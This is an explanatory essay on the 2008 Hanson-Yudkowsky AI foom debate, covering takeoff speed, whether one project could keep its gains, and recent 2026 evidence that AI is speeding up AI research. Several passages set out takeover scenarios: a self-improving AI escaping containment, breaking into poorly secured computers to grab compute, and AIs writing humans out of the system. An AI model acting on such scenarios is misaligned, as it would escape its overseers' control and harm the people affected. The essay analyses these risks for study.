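# The 2008 AI foom debate and its two pictures of where AI danger lies

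## The 2008 exchange and the ideas it started from

The AI foom debate was an argument about how artificial intelligence (AI) would overtake human beings, and about who or what would hold power afterwards. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, conducted most of it in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought there was a serious chance that a single AI, starting in a small project, would improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this very unlikely. Like Yudkowsky, he expected growth to speed up abruptly, but he thought software copies of human brains would drive the change and whole economies would go through it together.

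Each forecast implied a different danger. If one AI ends up with all the power, nearly everything depends on that AI's goals. If power stays spread among many competitors, the worry is that competition will harm them and everyone else by pushing wages down to subsistence, starting arms races, or leading a state or firm to try to seize control before its rivals can.

### The posts, the live debate and the book

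Hanson had laid out the historical half of his case in June 2008, in several posts and a magazine article. He argued that growth had been fairly steady for very long periods and had jumped to a faster rate only a few times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. To him, another jump seemed due within a century or so.

The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor reviewing the plans of "UberTool", a company that would improve its own tools in private, using each to help improve the others, until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The next day he named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, then lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson asked why, if nobody would bet on UberTool, anyone should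 bet on a small team's AI doing the same thing.

Some fifty posts followed in under five weeks. In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Their main disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

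Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and James Miller, an economist like Hanson, wrote guest posts. Shulman argued on 22 November that the technology Hanson expected, copied brains, could allow the first project or government that had it to take over the world. A day later he argued that copied workers facing deletion would probably rebel. Miller predicted that the American and Chinese militaries would race each other and take huge risks with safety. Hanson answered Shulman on 24 November and began to wrap up the discussion on 7 December. Yudkowsky wrote the last post on 15 December, by which time neither he nor Hanson had persuaded the other.

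Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, in person, for about ninety minutes at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky described his scenario with a phrase borrowed from someone else, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson granted at the outset that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the possibility, but he disagreed about how likely it was.

Nearly all of this is available in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), published by Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped found in 2000 under another name. One of the two parties therefore influenced how the record reached later readers, though the posts give Hanson roughly equal room. The book also includes a transcript of the 2011 debate, a technical report by Yudkowsky and a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala. According to LessWrong's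 reference page of the same title, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, asked Sotala for the summary in spring 2012.

Sotala arranged the material by argument, and many readers will find his 56 pages easier than the posts. He starts from Yudkowsky's notion of "optimization power", a process's ability to reach outcomes that chance would almost never produce. He then covers Hanson's complaint that nobody has tested this notion on ordinary cases, the dispute over whether minds get their power from a few deep design ideas or from a large amount of accumulated knowledge, and the dispute over whether one group could pull away from the world economy. The Swedish statistician Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, called the summary competent and fair but thought it added very little. The summary omits Shulman's and Miller's posts and the prospect of copied minds working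 for subsistence wages. Anyone who knows the debate only through this summary will think it was about speed and concentration, and will miss most of what the participants said about the dangers of a crowded world.

### What both sides took for granted

The oldest idea in the debate is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Yudkowsky credited Good when Hanson seemed to treat the idea as Yudkowsky's own, and he explained it to the Jane Street audience as follows. Suppose people build a machine that is smarter than they are. Smart people design machines, so the new machine is also better than they are at designing machines. It builds a smarter successor or rewrites parts of itself, and the result is even better at designing machines. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for this loop, in which an AI improves the processes by which it makes improvements.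 Yudkowsky distinguished the idea from the popular belief that technology in general is accelerating. Good's argument depends only on enough progress, at any pace, to produce the first such machine. It does not specify how quickly the loop runs, or whether it runs inside one machine or across thousands.

Whole-brain emulation is another way to create machine intelligence. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run the resulting model on a computer, where it would think and talk as the original person did. This would require good scanners, good models of brain cells and a lot of computing power, but not a theory of intelligence. Anyone who had the software could copy it, and could run it faster on faster hardware. Hanson had been writing about the economics of such copies since 1994. In his posts he first called them "bots", then suggested "ems". Yudkowsky agreed to the name,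 though he wondered what had been wrong with "uploads".

Hanson guessed that ems, or computer emulations of scanned human brains, would come first, in two to six decades. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly before then. AI has not followed either route very closely. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text and other data.

The debaters took the word "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had set it out in a 2006 paper. A singleton is a world order, good or bad, with one decision-making entity at the highest level. Yudkowsky's examples included a superintelligent AI with technology that nobody else has, a federal world government with its own army, and a sort of operating system for the galaxy that obeys an 80% vote of the population. Later writers call the opposite condition a multipolar world, in which several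 powers persist and none can overrule the rest.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for an AI with goals that are good for humanity and "unFriendly" for any other AI, which people now mostly call misaligned. The everyday meaning of "unFriendly" misled people, because such an AI may simply have other goals and a use for the matter that people are made of, without feeling any hostility.

### Three questions under one word

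The debaters used "foom" broadly to describe a rapid increase in an AI's abilities. The neutral term is "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humanity. The debaters disagreed about three separate aspects of takeoff.

The debate involves three questions. The first is how fast AI takeoff will be. A takeoff counts as foom if it happens too fast for the people watching to react in time. The second is who keeps the gains. In a local takeoff, a single project or AI outgrows the rest of the world combined, while in a distributed one, the gains spread through many firms, states and AIs that trade with and copy each other. The third is what the winner or winners will want.

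Almost from the start, the debaters confused the question of whether takeoff would be local with the question of what goals an AI would have. On 16 November Hanson posted a list of fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor in an industry pulls ahead of the others, such as how easily information leaks and whether firms share standards. He called the list "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that the list was about local versus global takeoff, not goals, and that a mind could be more powerful than everything else on Earth and still be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded a sentence, but both sides continued to mix the two questions. Two weeks later Hanson described winner-take-all technology as a kind of total war, and Yudkowsky protested that having the option to take over the world does not determine how anyone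 would use it.

Ems show that one answer does not determine the others. Suppose that ems arrive and the world economy begins to double every month. If the design leaks within weeks, thousands of firms run ems and nobody rules the world. If one government keeps the design secret and copies only people whose loyalty it has tested, it could come to rule everyone, even though the technology and the speed are the same. Shulman described such a project in his comments on 22 November. The project's success would not determine what it did next. Hanson imagined a Stalin leading it, and Shulman replied that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might just as well. If the design leaked, the ems might also either respect the property of the old human population or take it.

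The answers about speed and locality depend on each other in one respect. A rival needs time to catch up, so the leader's advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with its head start. A team that is three months ahead gains little from a takeoff that lasts ten years, but the same lead may be decisive if the takeoff is over in a week. Hanson saw this, which is why he kept returning to speed even though he thought locality was the main point of disagreement.

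### Where each side stood

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent, gave the most compact statement of Yudkowsky's view in "Stuck In Throat" on 30 November. As Hanson understood the view, some fairly stupid AI will probably begin to make itself smarter within the next few decades. It will improve slowly and quietly at first, then so fast that it goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. It will keep the gains because it can change its basic mental architecture and the society around it cannot. Once it is smart, nobody can contain it. Its behaviour while weak is no guide to its goals, and its makers do not know those goals unless they have carefully proved what they are. Anyone who cannot stop all the other attempts should therefore try to be first with a Friendly AI.

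Hanson added that he would agree with that last step, the strategy, if he accepted the premises, but he did not. He found the growth rate hardest to accept, as it was far out of line with past trends and with what most AI researchers had told him.

In the list of positions he posted on 11 December, Yudkowsky was less extreme about time than Hanson's paraphrase suggests. His argument held whether a foom took two years or a week. Hanson replied that if an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before. He was firmer about goals than in Hanson's paraphrase, calling the unFriendly outcome the default case, which happens when researchers with shallow understanding succeed in building AI. A few days earlier, he had also pointed out that his worry did not strictly need a single winner, because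 a community of AIs might keep pace with one another, leave humanity far behind, and find it convenient to write the slow humans out of the system.

Hanson's answers were also consistent with each other. He expected a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than before. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but it would leave rivals time to react. He did not think one project could keep the gains, because information leaks, firms depend on their suppliers and customers, and the leading em project would probably be no more than a year ahead of the next. Its owners might become extremely rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world, but no more than Britain once did. He cared less about what the winners wanted, since ems would begin as copies of people and would have reasons to preserve the laws and property rights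 that kept the peace among themselves. He expected values to drift over time, as they always had, and did not find that terrible.

Hanson himself forecast the crowded world. Owners would copy the most productive ems until wages fell close to the bare cost of running them, and would shut down copies whose training had gone out of date. He said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished it to be, but he did not regard this future as a disaster, because he thought people would authorise new copies only if they expected those copies to have lives worth living. His opponents called it a catastrophe. Shulman wrote of an "apocalyptic competitive scenario" that a leading power might be right to prevent. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", and took some of his bleakest phrases for it, such as burning the cosmic commons, from the titles of Hanson's papers.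 Hanson was alarmed instead by the idea of a project taking over the world to save it, which looked to him like a declaration of war on everyone else, and he feared that enough talk of total war would bring one about.

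## How fast a self-improving AI could grow

Hanson found the speed of growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's forecast to accept. Yudkowsky had given his reasons for expecting that speed in June 2008, five months before the main exchange, in a post on the history of optimization. He counted both natural selection and human thought as optimization.

### The level that stayed the same

Yudkowsky divided each process into two levels. The object level holds the products, such as cats and butterflies. The meta level is whatever produces them, which in biology means mutation, recombination and reproduction. A cat is far more complicated than these mechanisms but has almost no influence on them. Occasionally a product changes the process, as cells and sex did, and biologists organise the history of life around these few events.

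Writing and science changed how people think, but human brains still have the same parts as those of the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it automatically, because people cannot rewrite their own brains. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected level" because it stays the same while science builds on science.

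In Yudkowsky's account, past optimizers worked at a steady rate, but their products accumulated faster and faster because each invention made others easier to reach. If an AI could redesign itself down to its machine code, no part of its design would be off limits, and every improvement could make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky described this as folding the graph of optimization in against optimization out in on itself. A weak AI would gain nothing from being able to edit itself, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being able to rewrite its brain. But he expected an AI that understood its own design to improve faster than the historical trend.

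Yudkowsky expected people to reply that each further step might take exponentially more work. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the ancestors of humans, and that later improvements in their brains do not seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. This is some evidence that progress does not become drastically harder just below human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about progress above that level, and Yudkowsky said that such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

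Yudkowsky was arguing against Hanson, who expected the next era of growth to double the world economy about once a month. Yudkowsky did not see how one figure could fit every possible invention. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the doubling time to about seven years, because people with slightly better brains would still be doing the work. He saw no reason for a self-improving AI that ran at transistor speeds to take as long as a month.

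### Cascades, cycles and the Fermi pile

In late November Yudkowsky listed five ways a process could jump ahead without any outside push. In a cascade, one improvement opens the way to another, which opens the way to more. He thought this might explain why humans differ so much from chimpanzees, though the two separated only a few million years ago and share about 95% of their DNA. In a cycle, one step repeats and its output feeds back into it. An insight is a piece of understanding that shortens a long search. In recursion, the process improves whatever is doing the improving. The last is "magic", his word for methods nobody has thought of yet.

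Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the split releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Each layer the team added raised k a little. On 2 December they pulled out the last control rod, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count began doubling every two minutes.

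After n generations the count has grown by a factor of k to the power n, so with k at 1.0006 it takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155, generations to double. Since the count doubled every two minutes, each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. With k at 0.9994, the count would have halved every two minutes. A change in k of about a tenth of one percent separates a pile that dies down from one that grows a billionfold in an hour if nobody stops it. Yudkowsky wanted readers to notice that the "algorithm" is the same whether k is above or below 1.

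The physics also supports his opponents' case. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting atom at once and cause the next split within about a thousandth of a second. Roughly 0.65% come out seconds later, from the decay of the fragments. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons could not quite sustain the reaction alone, so its growth depended on the late ones, which gave Fermi's team minutes to react. Had k been above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons would have been enough, and the doubling time would have fallen to a second or less. Crossing the threshold therefore guarantees growth, but the slowest necessary step sets the pace. In AI research, that step could be training runs, experiments or chip manufacturing.

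Yudkowsky thought a sudden gain in resources could push an AI over the threshold even if it had discovered nothing new. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years, which means it has practically stalled. It then breaks into poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents a large number of them. If ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement will also run on the larger hardware. He noted that evolution took about five million years to make our ancestors' brains five times larger, while an AI might move onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

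Yudkowsky expected a further jump once an AI could do AI theory well enough, say, to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Being able to edit its own code would not be enough. Before that point, progress might come from weaker cascades or depend on human programmers. He did not expect self-improvement to explode as soon as it began, although the word "foom" can suggest that.

### What the growth equations imply

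Yudkowsky gave the folded graph a mathematical form in early December. If a bondholder keeps a fixed sum invested and spends the interest, the total interest collected grows in a straight line, y = m·t, whereas reinvesting the interest makes the investment compound, with dy/dt = m·y and y = e^(m·t) from a starting value of 1. He then argued that a chain of such feedbacks should either peter out or go foom. A gentle takeoff, he wrote, would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

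A slightly more general equation, dy/dt = m·y^a, can be used to check this. Here y is the AI's ability, m sets the initial speed, and the exponent a sets how strongly present ability feeds back into further improvement. Each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before it. Every case in the table starts at y = 1 with m = 0.1 per year.

| Exponent a | Solution | First doubling | Later doublings |
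|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3 years | each 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years | all the same |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.05t)², infinite after 20 years | 5.9 years | each 29% shorter than the last |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t), infinite after 10 years | 5 years | each half as long as the last |

Yudkowsky said he did not mean such equations literally. Nothing real becomes infinite, so an infinite value means only that growth speeds up until it reaches a limit not included in the equation.

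He was right that a steady doubling time requires an exponent of exactly 1, but people could follow a takeoff whose doubling time changes. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and the AI's ability grows a thousandfold before the doubling time has halved. With an exponent of 0.9, doublings gradually take longer, but growth never levels off. The starting speed also matters. If the exponent is 2 and the first doubling takes fifty years, the explosion comes a century after growth begins.

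When readers pressed him, Yudkowsky restated the claim in terms of human reaction times. He argued that most possible speeds are either far too slow for people to care about or far too fast for them to respond to, just as most temperatures in the universe are too cold or too hot to live in. This is a better argument than the one about exact laws, but he treats the speed as if it could be anything. A real project starts at the speed of human researchers, because they do the early work, and it relies on the human economy for parts and power for some time afterwards. The AI therefore begins in the narrow range between too slow and too fast, and the question is how quickly it leaves that range.

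The equation also omits inputs that grow by themselves. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research whose simplified form is dy/dt = m·L·y^b, where L is the number of researchers and b is below 1 because ideas get harder to find. If L grows at a steady rate n, then for any such b, y settles into steady growth at the rate n/(1−b). This is one explanation of why technology can improve exponentially for a long time without fine tuning. The model also gives Yudkowsky's folding a precise meaning. Once AIs do the research, and better AI is equivalent to more researchers, L rises in step with y and the exponent goes from b to 1 + b. Growth then accelerates if b is above zero and slows if b is below zero, so the question he raised in 2008 depends on the sign of b, which people can try to measure.

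### Hanson's growth modes and his test of the theory

Hanson called the steady eras in his historical case "growth modes" and gave each one a doubling time in a 2000 paper and again in the summer of 2008. Before humans, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 30 million years. The human economy, judged by population, doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming was nearly 300 times as fast as foraging, and industry was about 60 times as fast as farming.

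If the next jump resembles the last two, the economy will then double every three weeks to three months, approximately. Hanson's published forecasts were similar or shorter. He predicted a doubling time of days rather than years in the 2000 paper, and of a week to a month in his 2008 magazine article. So he was predicting a larger shock than the industrial revolution, but unlike Yudkowsky he derived its rate from past growth.

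The method relies on only a few transitions, and there is no agreed account of what caused them. But other people can check it, and Hanson wanted the alternative to be checkable too. In June, replying to Yudkowsky, he turned the theory of protected levels into a ranking of what should have increased growth the most. New optimization processes, such as natural selection or human culture, should have come first, followed by changes to how such a process works, such as sex, writing or science, and then by ordinary inventions.

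Hanson then compared the theory with what had happened. The fossil record has five main dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. At most two of them fit the second rank, and none fits the first. He granted that fossils were poor evidence. The human record is better, and it shows the arrivals of humans, farming and industry as about equally large, though the theory seems to require that the arrival of humans be by far the largest. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming but probably did not cause it, since few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

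Yudkowsky replied that he had not even thought of farming as a major innovation, and that Hanson was reading too much into the post. This is a fair defence of the post, but it weakens the theory as an explanation of history. If the theory does not predict how large an innovation farming should have been, past growth can neither support it nor count against it. Hanson's last and stronger point was that the ability to change one's own design need not bring the wisdom to change it usefully, so an invention that supplied only the ability might not be very dramatic. Yudkowsky made the same point with his chimpanzee example, but they disagreed about whether the wisdom would arrive suddenly.

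In early December Hanson turned his complaint into a general rule that people should test an idea on near cases before applying it to far ones. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone with doubts should first try the markets on many questions that would be settled quickly. Similarly, someone with a theory of how Einstein had great insights should check whether it also explains small, everyday insights. Hanson wanted people to test the concepts of recursion and optimization power on firms, cities or industries before relying on them for the most unusual event in history. A weakness of the rule is that familiar cases will not reveal when a new event breaks a pattern they all followed. Still, the rule does not exclude the foom hypothesis. It requires measurements of the parts,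 such as how quickly research gets harder, and these measurements are available.

### Reinvestment curves and a slower takeoff

Yudkowsky moved some way towards this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report of 2013. He named the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intellectual work an AI can do after using its earlier work to get larger or faster hardware or better algorithms. He collected evidence from human evolution, chess programs and improvements in computer chips, and showed how hard it was to interpret. Larger brains in our ancestors, for example, might mean that each extra bit of brain brought a growing return, or that some change in ancestral life made the same return worth more. He proposed that each side write down its curves for these returns and say which ones history had ruled out. The report's main achievement was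 to turn an argument about analogies into one about a quantity, though it did not settle on a curve.

The best-known reply to the idea of a sudden takeoff came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so a takeoff could be slow by his definition and still be too fast for most institutions to handle.

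His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that one will already matter a great deal. He applied this to self-improvement, arguing that AIs that are mediocre at AI research will have sped up the field before a brilliant one arrives. He also responded to the argument based on chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting our ancestors for their ability to invent technology, he argued, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product of other changes, whereas AI developers are constantly trying to make useful systems and are likely to pick up such gains as they become available.

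Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky expected AI to have only a modest effect on world output until very late, partly because regulation and habit would keep it out of much of the economy, and he distrusted smooth curves fitted after the fact. Christiano thought that large investments and many competitors would leave few great leaps to find. They had trouble finding a bet because they expected much the same things in the near term. They did disagree on the odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by at least two to one. That is weak evidence, and the result surprised both of them.

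### Measuring the returns to research

Researchers have now estimated the number that the growth equations depend on. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, asked what would happen if AIs did all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They used r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose r is 1.2. A doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last. The doubled workforce finishes it in 11% less time than the last one took, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes longer than the last. The dividing line is r = 1, which corresponds to b = 0 in Jones's equation.

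Their evidence came from fields with long records, such as computer vision, where one can compare growth in efficiency with growth in research. Hanson had asked for this kind of near case. Their central estimates of r were somewhat above 1, but the uncertainty extended well below 1. On their figures, an explosion in software alone was therefore more likely than not, but if r were only a little over 1, it would build up over many doublings.

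The best objection is that AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so a million brilliant AIs may not discover much if they have nothing to run their tests on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, in the example with r = 1.2, doubling the AI workforce on fixed chips raises the effective research effort by a factor of 1.46, less than the 1.78 that the next doubling needs. Each doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, so growth slows instead of exploding. Growth can still speed up if better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, as it often does, or if the AIs learn to choose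 their experiments better.

Other formulas allow much less substitution between labour and computing power, and some put a hard ceiling on what extra labour can add. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily one can replace the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model the two inputs were substitutes, so AI labour could make up for scarce chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as models grow, the inputs became complements, so scarce chips would limit progress. Because the same data support opposite answers, neither warrants much confidence.

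*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly addressed part of this question by measuring how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them. Each of its eight research tasks had a budget of forty hours on a single high-end chip. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. A model's score on a task is the computing time used in the best human attempt divided by the time the model needs to get equally far, so a model that needs ten hours to match what the expert achieved in twenty scores 2.

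The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. A researcher with a score of 2.3 benefits as much as if they had more than twice the time on a chip, so better judgement eases the bottleneck. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the probability that improvements in this judgement alone could drive an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%.

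However, the same experiment found no acceleration when judged only by the quality of the models' final results, not by how quickly they reached them. Quality relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback and supplied the problems, so they didn't test the separate skill of choosing a worthwhile problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill by giving models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

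### AI speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the whole loop, rather than its parts, comes from one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic invited it to examine internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

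The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, so readers have to take much on trust. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part that matters most to the argument about compute.

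Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost needed to maintain the pace keeps rising. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. Anthropic has also said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this overstates the real gain.

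Getting twice the progress from ten times the labour is strong feedback, but slow steps hold it back and set much of the pace, as with Fermi's late neutrons. It is less clear how much of the gain came from AI. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and calculates that if Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop depends partly on money and chips, and will slow down when those become hard to get.

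Another problem with treating these numbers as proof of a foom is that, in the equation dy/dt = m·y^a, a one-time rise in m can double the pace of progress, just as a high exponent can. If AI tools make research twice as fast and then add nothing more, progress continues at the new rate. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether the speed-up itself keeps growing.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project barely changed its forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's findings that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by that date. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless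 developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs.

They reached this date in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research judgement gives the summer of 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives the middle of 2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7. If they also assume that the speed-up was 1.2 in May, which implies a slower rise, the date moves later. Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. But the straight-line estimate is hard to dismiss, because it predicts an AI that could start an intelligence explosion without assuming that one is already under way.

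The doubling time of the world economy, which Hanson used as his measure in 2008, has hardly changed. World output still grows at about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. This also fits Yudkowsky's view, since he said in 2021 that he expected such growth to continue until very late. But AI became economically important before it understood its own design. For several years millions of people have paid for systems that were mediocre at AI research and then improved, in the order that Christiano predicted. The self-improvement that METR measured depends on thousands of employees and enormous data centres, and bears little resemblance to an AI editing its source code in private.

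Christiano has since shortened his timelines considerably. In a November 2026 interview, described in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he said that very rapid progress was close and that AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause. If he is right about the timing and economic growth speeds up soon after, world output will probably double in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period, which would be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition.

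## Whether one project could keep the gains to itself

Even if AI progress becomes as fast as these forecasts suggest, which danger to expect depends less on its speed than on whether one project keeps the gains or many competitors share them. If one project keeps them, its goals or its AI's goals would decide everyone's future. Hanson therefore called locality "the real sticking point" in December 2008, and in 2011 he told the Jane Street audience that the debate was more about how local change would be than about how fast it might come.

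### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson based UberTool, his imaginary company, on the ordinary practice of using tools to improve other tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves especially quickly because each one helps improve the next, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he counted no more than three in human history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's managers are betting that their storm will keep going inside a single company.

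In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. He foresaw much of what such tools would look like, and his team built many of them. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at building tools. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he doubted that a few missing insights were to blame for the team's result. If he is right, a team that works in secret cuts itself off from most of the progress it needs.

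Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but his explanation did not rule out an AI doing so. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer could help with. Someone might expect a word processor to make writers 20% more productive by saving them effort at the typewriter. If it saves only a tenth as much effort as he expects, the gain is 2%. The hard part, coming up with good sentences and arguments, still happens inside a brain that the software cannot change.

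His other explanation was about where a company's progress comes from. If a company makes only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. If technology everywhere doubles in quality every ten years, this company will need two thousand years to become twice as good as its rivals. With the same productivity gain, a company that makes 90% of the progress it uses would progress 45% faster and need only about twenty-two years.

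Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's conclusion for companies like Engelbart's. He thought an AI would be different because it could itself do the thinking that a company gets from thousands of outside engineers, and so raise the share of progress made in-house. Most of the later argument about locality is about how far that share could rise.

### What widens or narrows a lead

On 16 November, Hanson listed fifteen factors that can be used to compare AI with other industries. Differences in resources widen a lead, because a firm with ten times the computers can test more ideas. Cumulative advantage widens it further when a firm that wins one round earns the money to win the next.

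Hanson used the term "lumpy design" for products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose instead that quality depends on a hundred equally important choices, and each firm has an even chance of getting each one right. About 96% of firms will get between 40 and 60 right, so the best will not be far ahead. But if everything depends on one difficult choice, a single firm may get it right while the others have nothing.

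Information leaks also limit the leader's advantage by letting rivals copy what works. Shared standards make the leaks more useful, because a copied improvement is more likely to work in a rival's system. Firms that buy parts from each other are less likely to end up far apart, since the winner's success enriches its suppliers.

Hanson thought gains had spread more evenly with each big change in history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, and humans displaced their closest relatives. But farming spread about equally through farmers taking new land and through neighbours who copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained from being early in the industrial revolution, but it depended on the rest of northern Europe and never ruled it. Hanson explained the trend mainly by information leaking more easily. The trend is weak evidence because it rests on so few cases, though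 it fits the factors on his list.

Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added some of his own. He cared most about recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He also pointed out that some resources are exclusive. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs.

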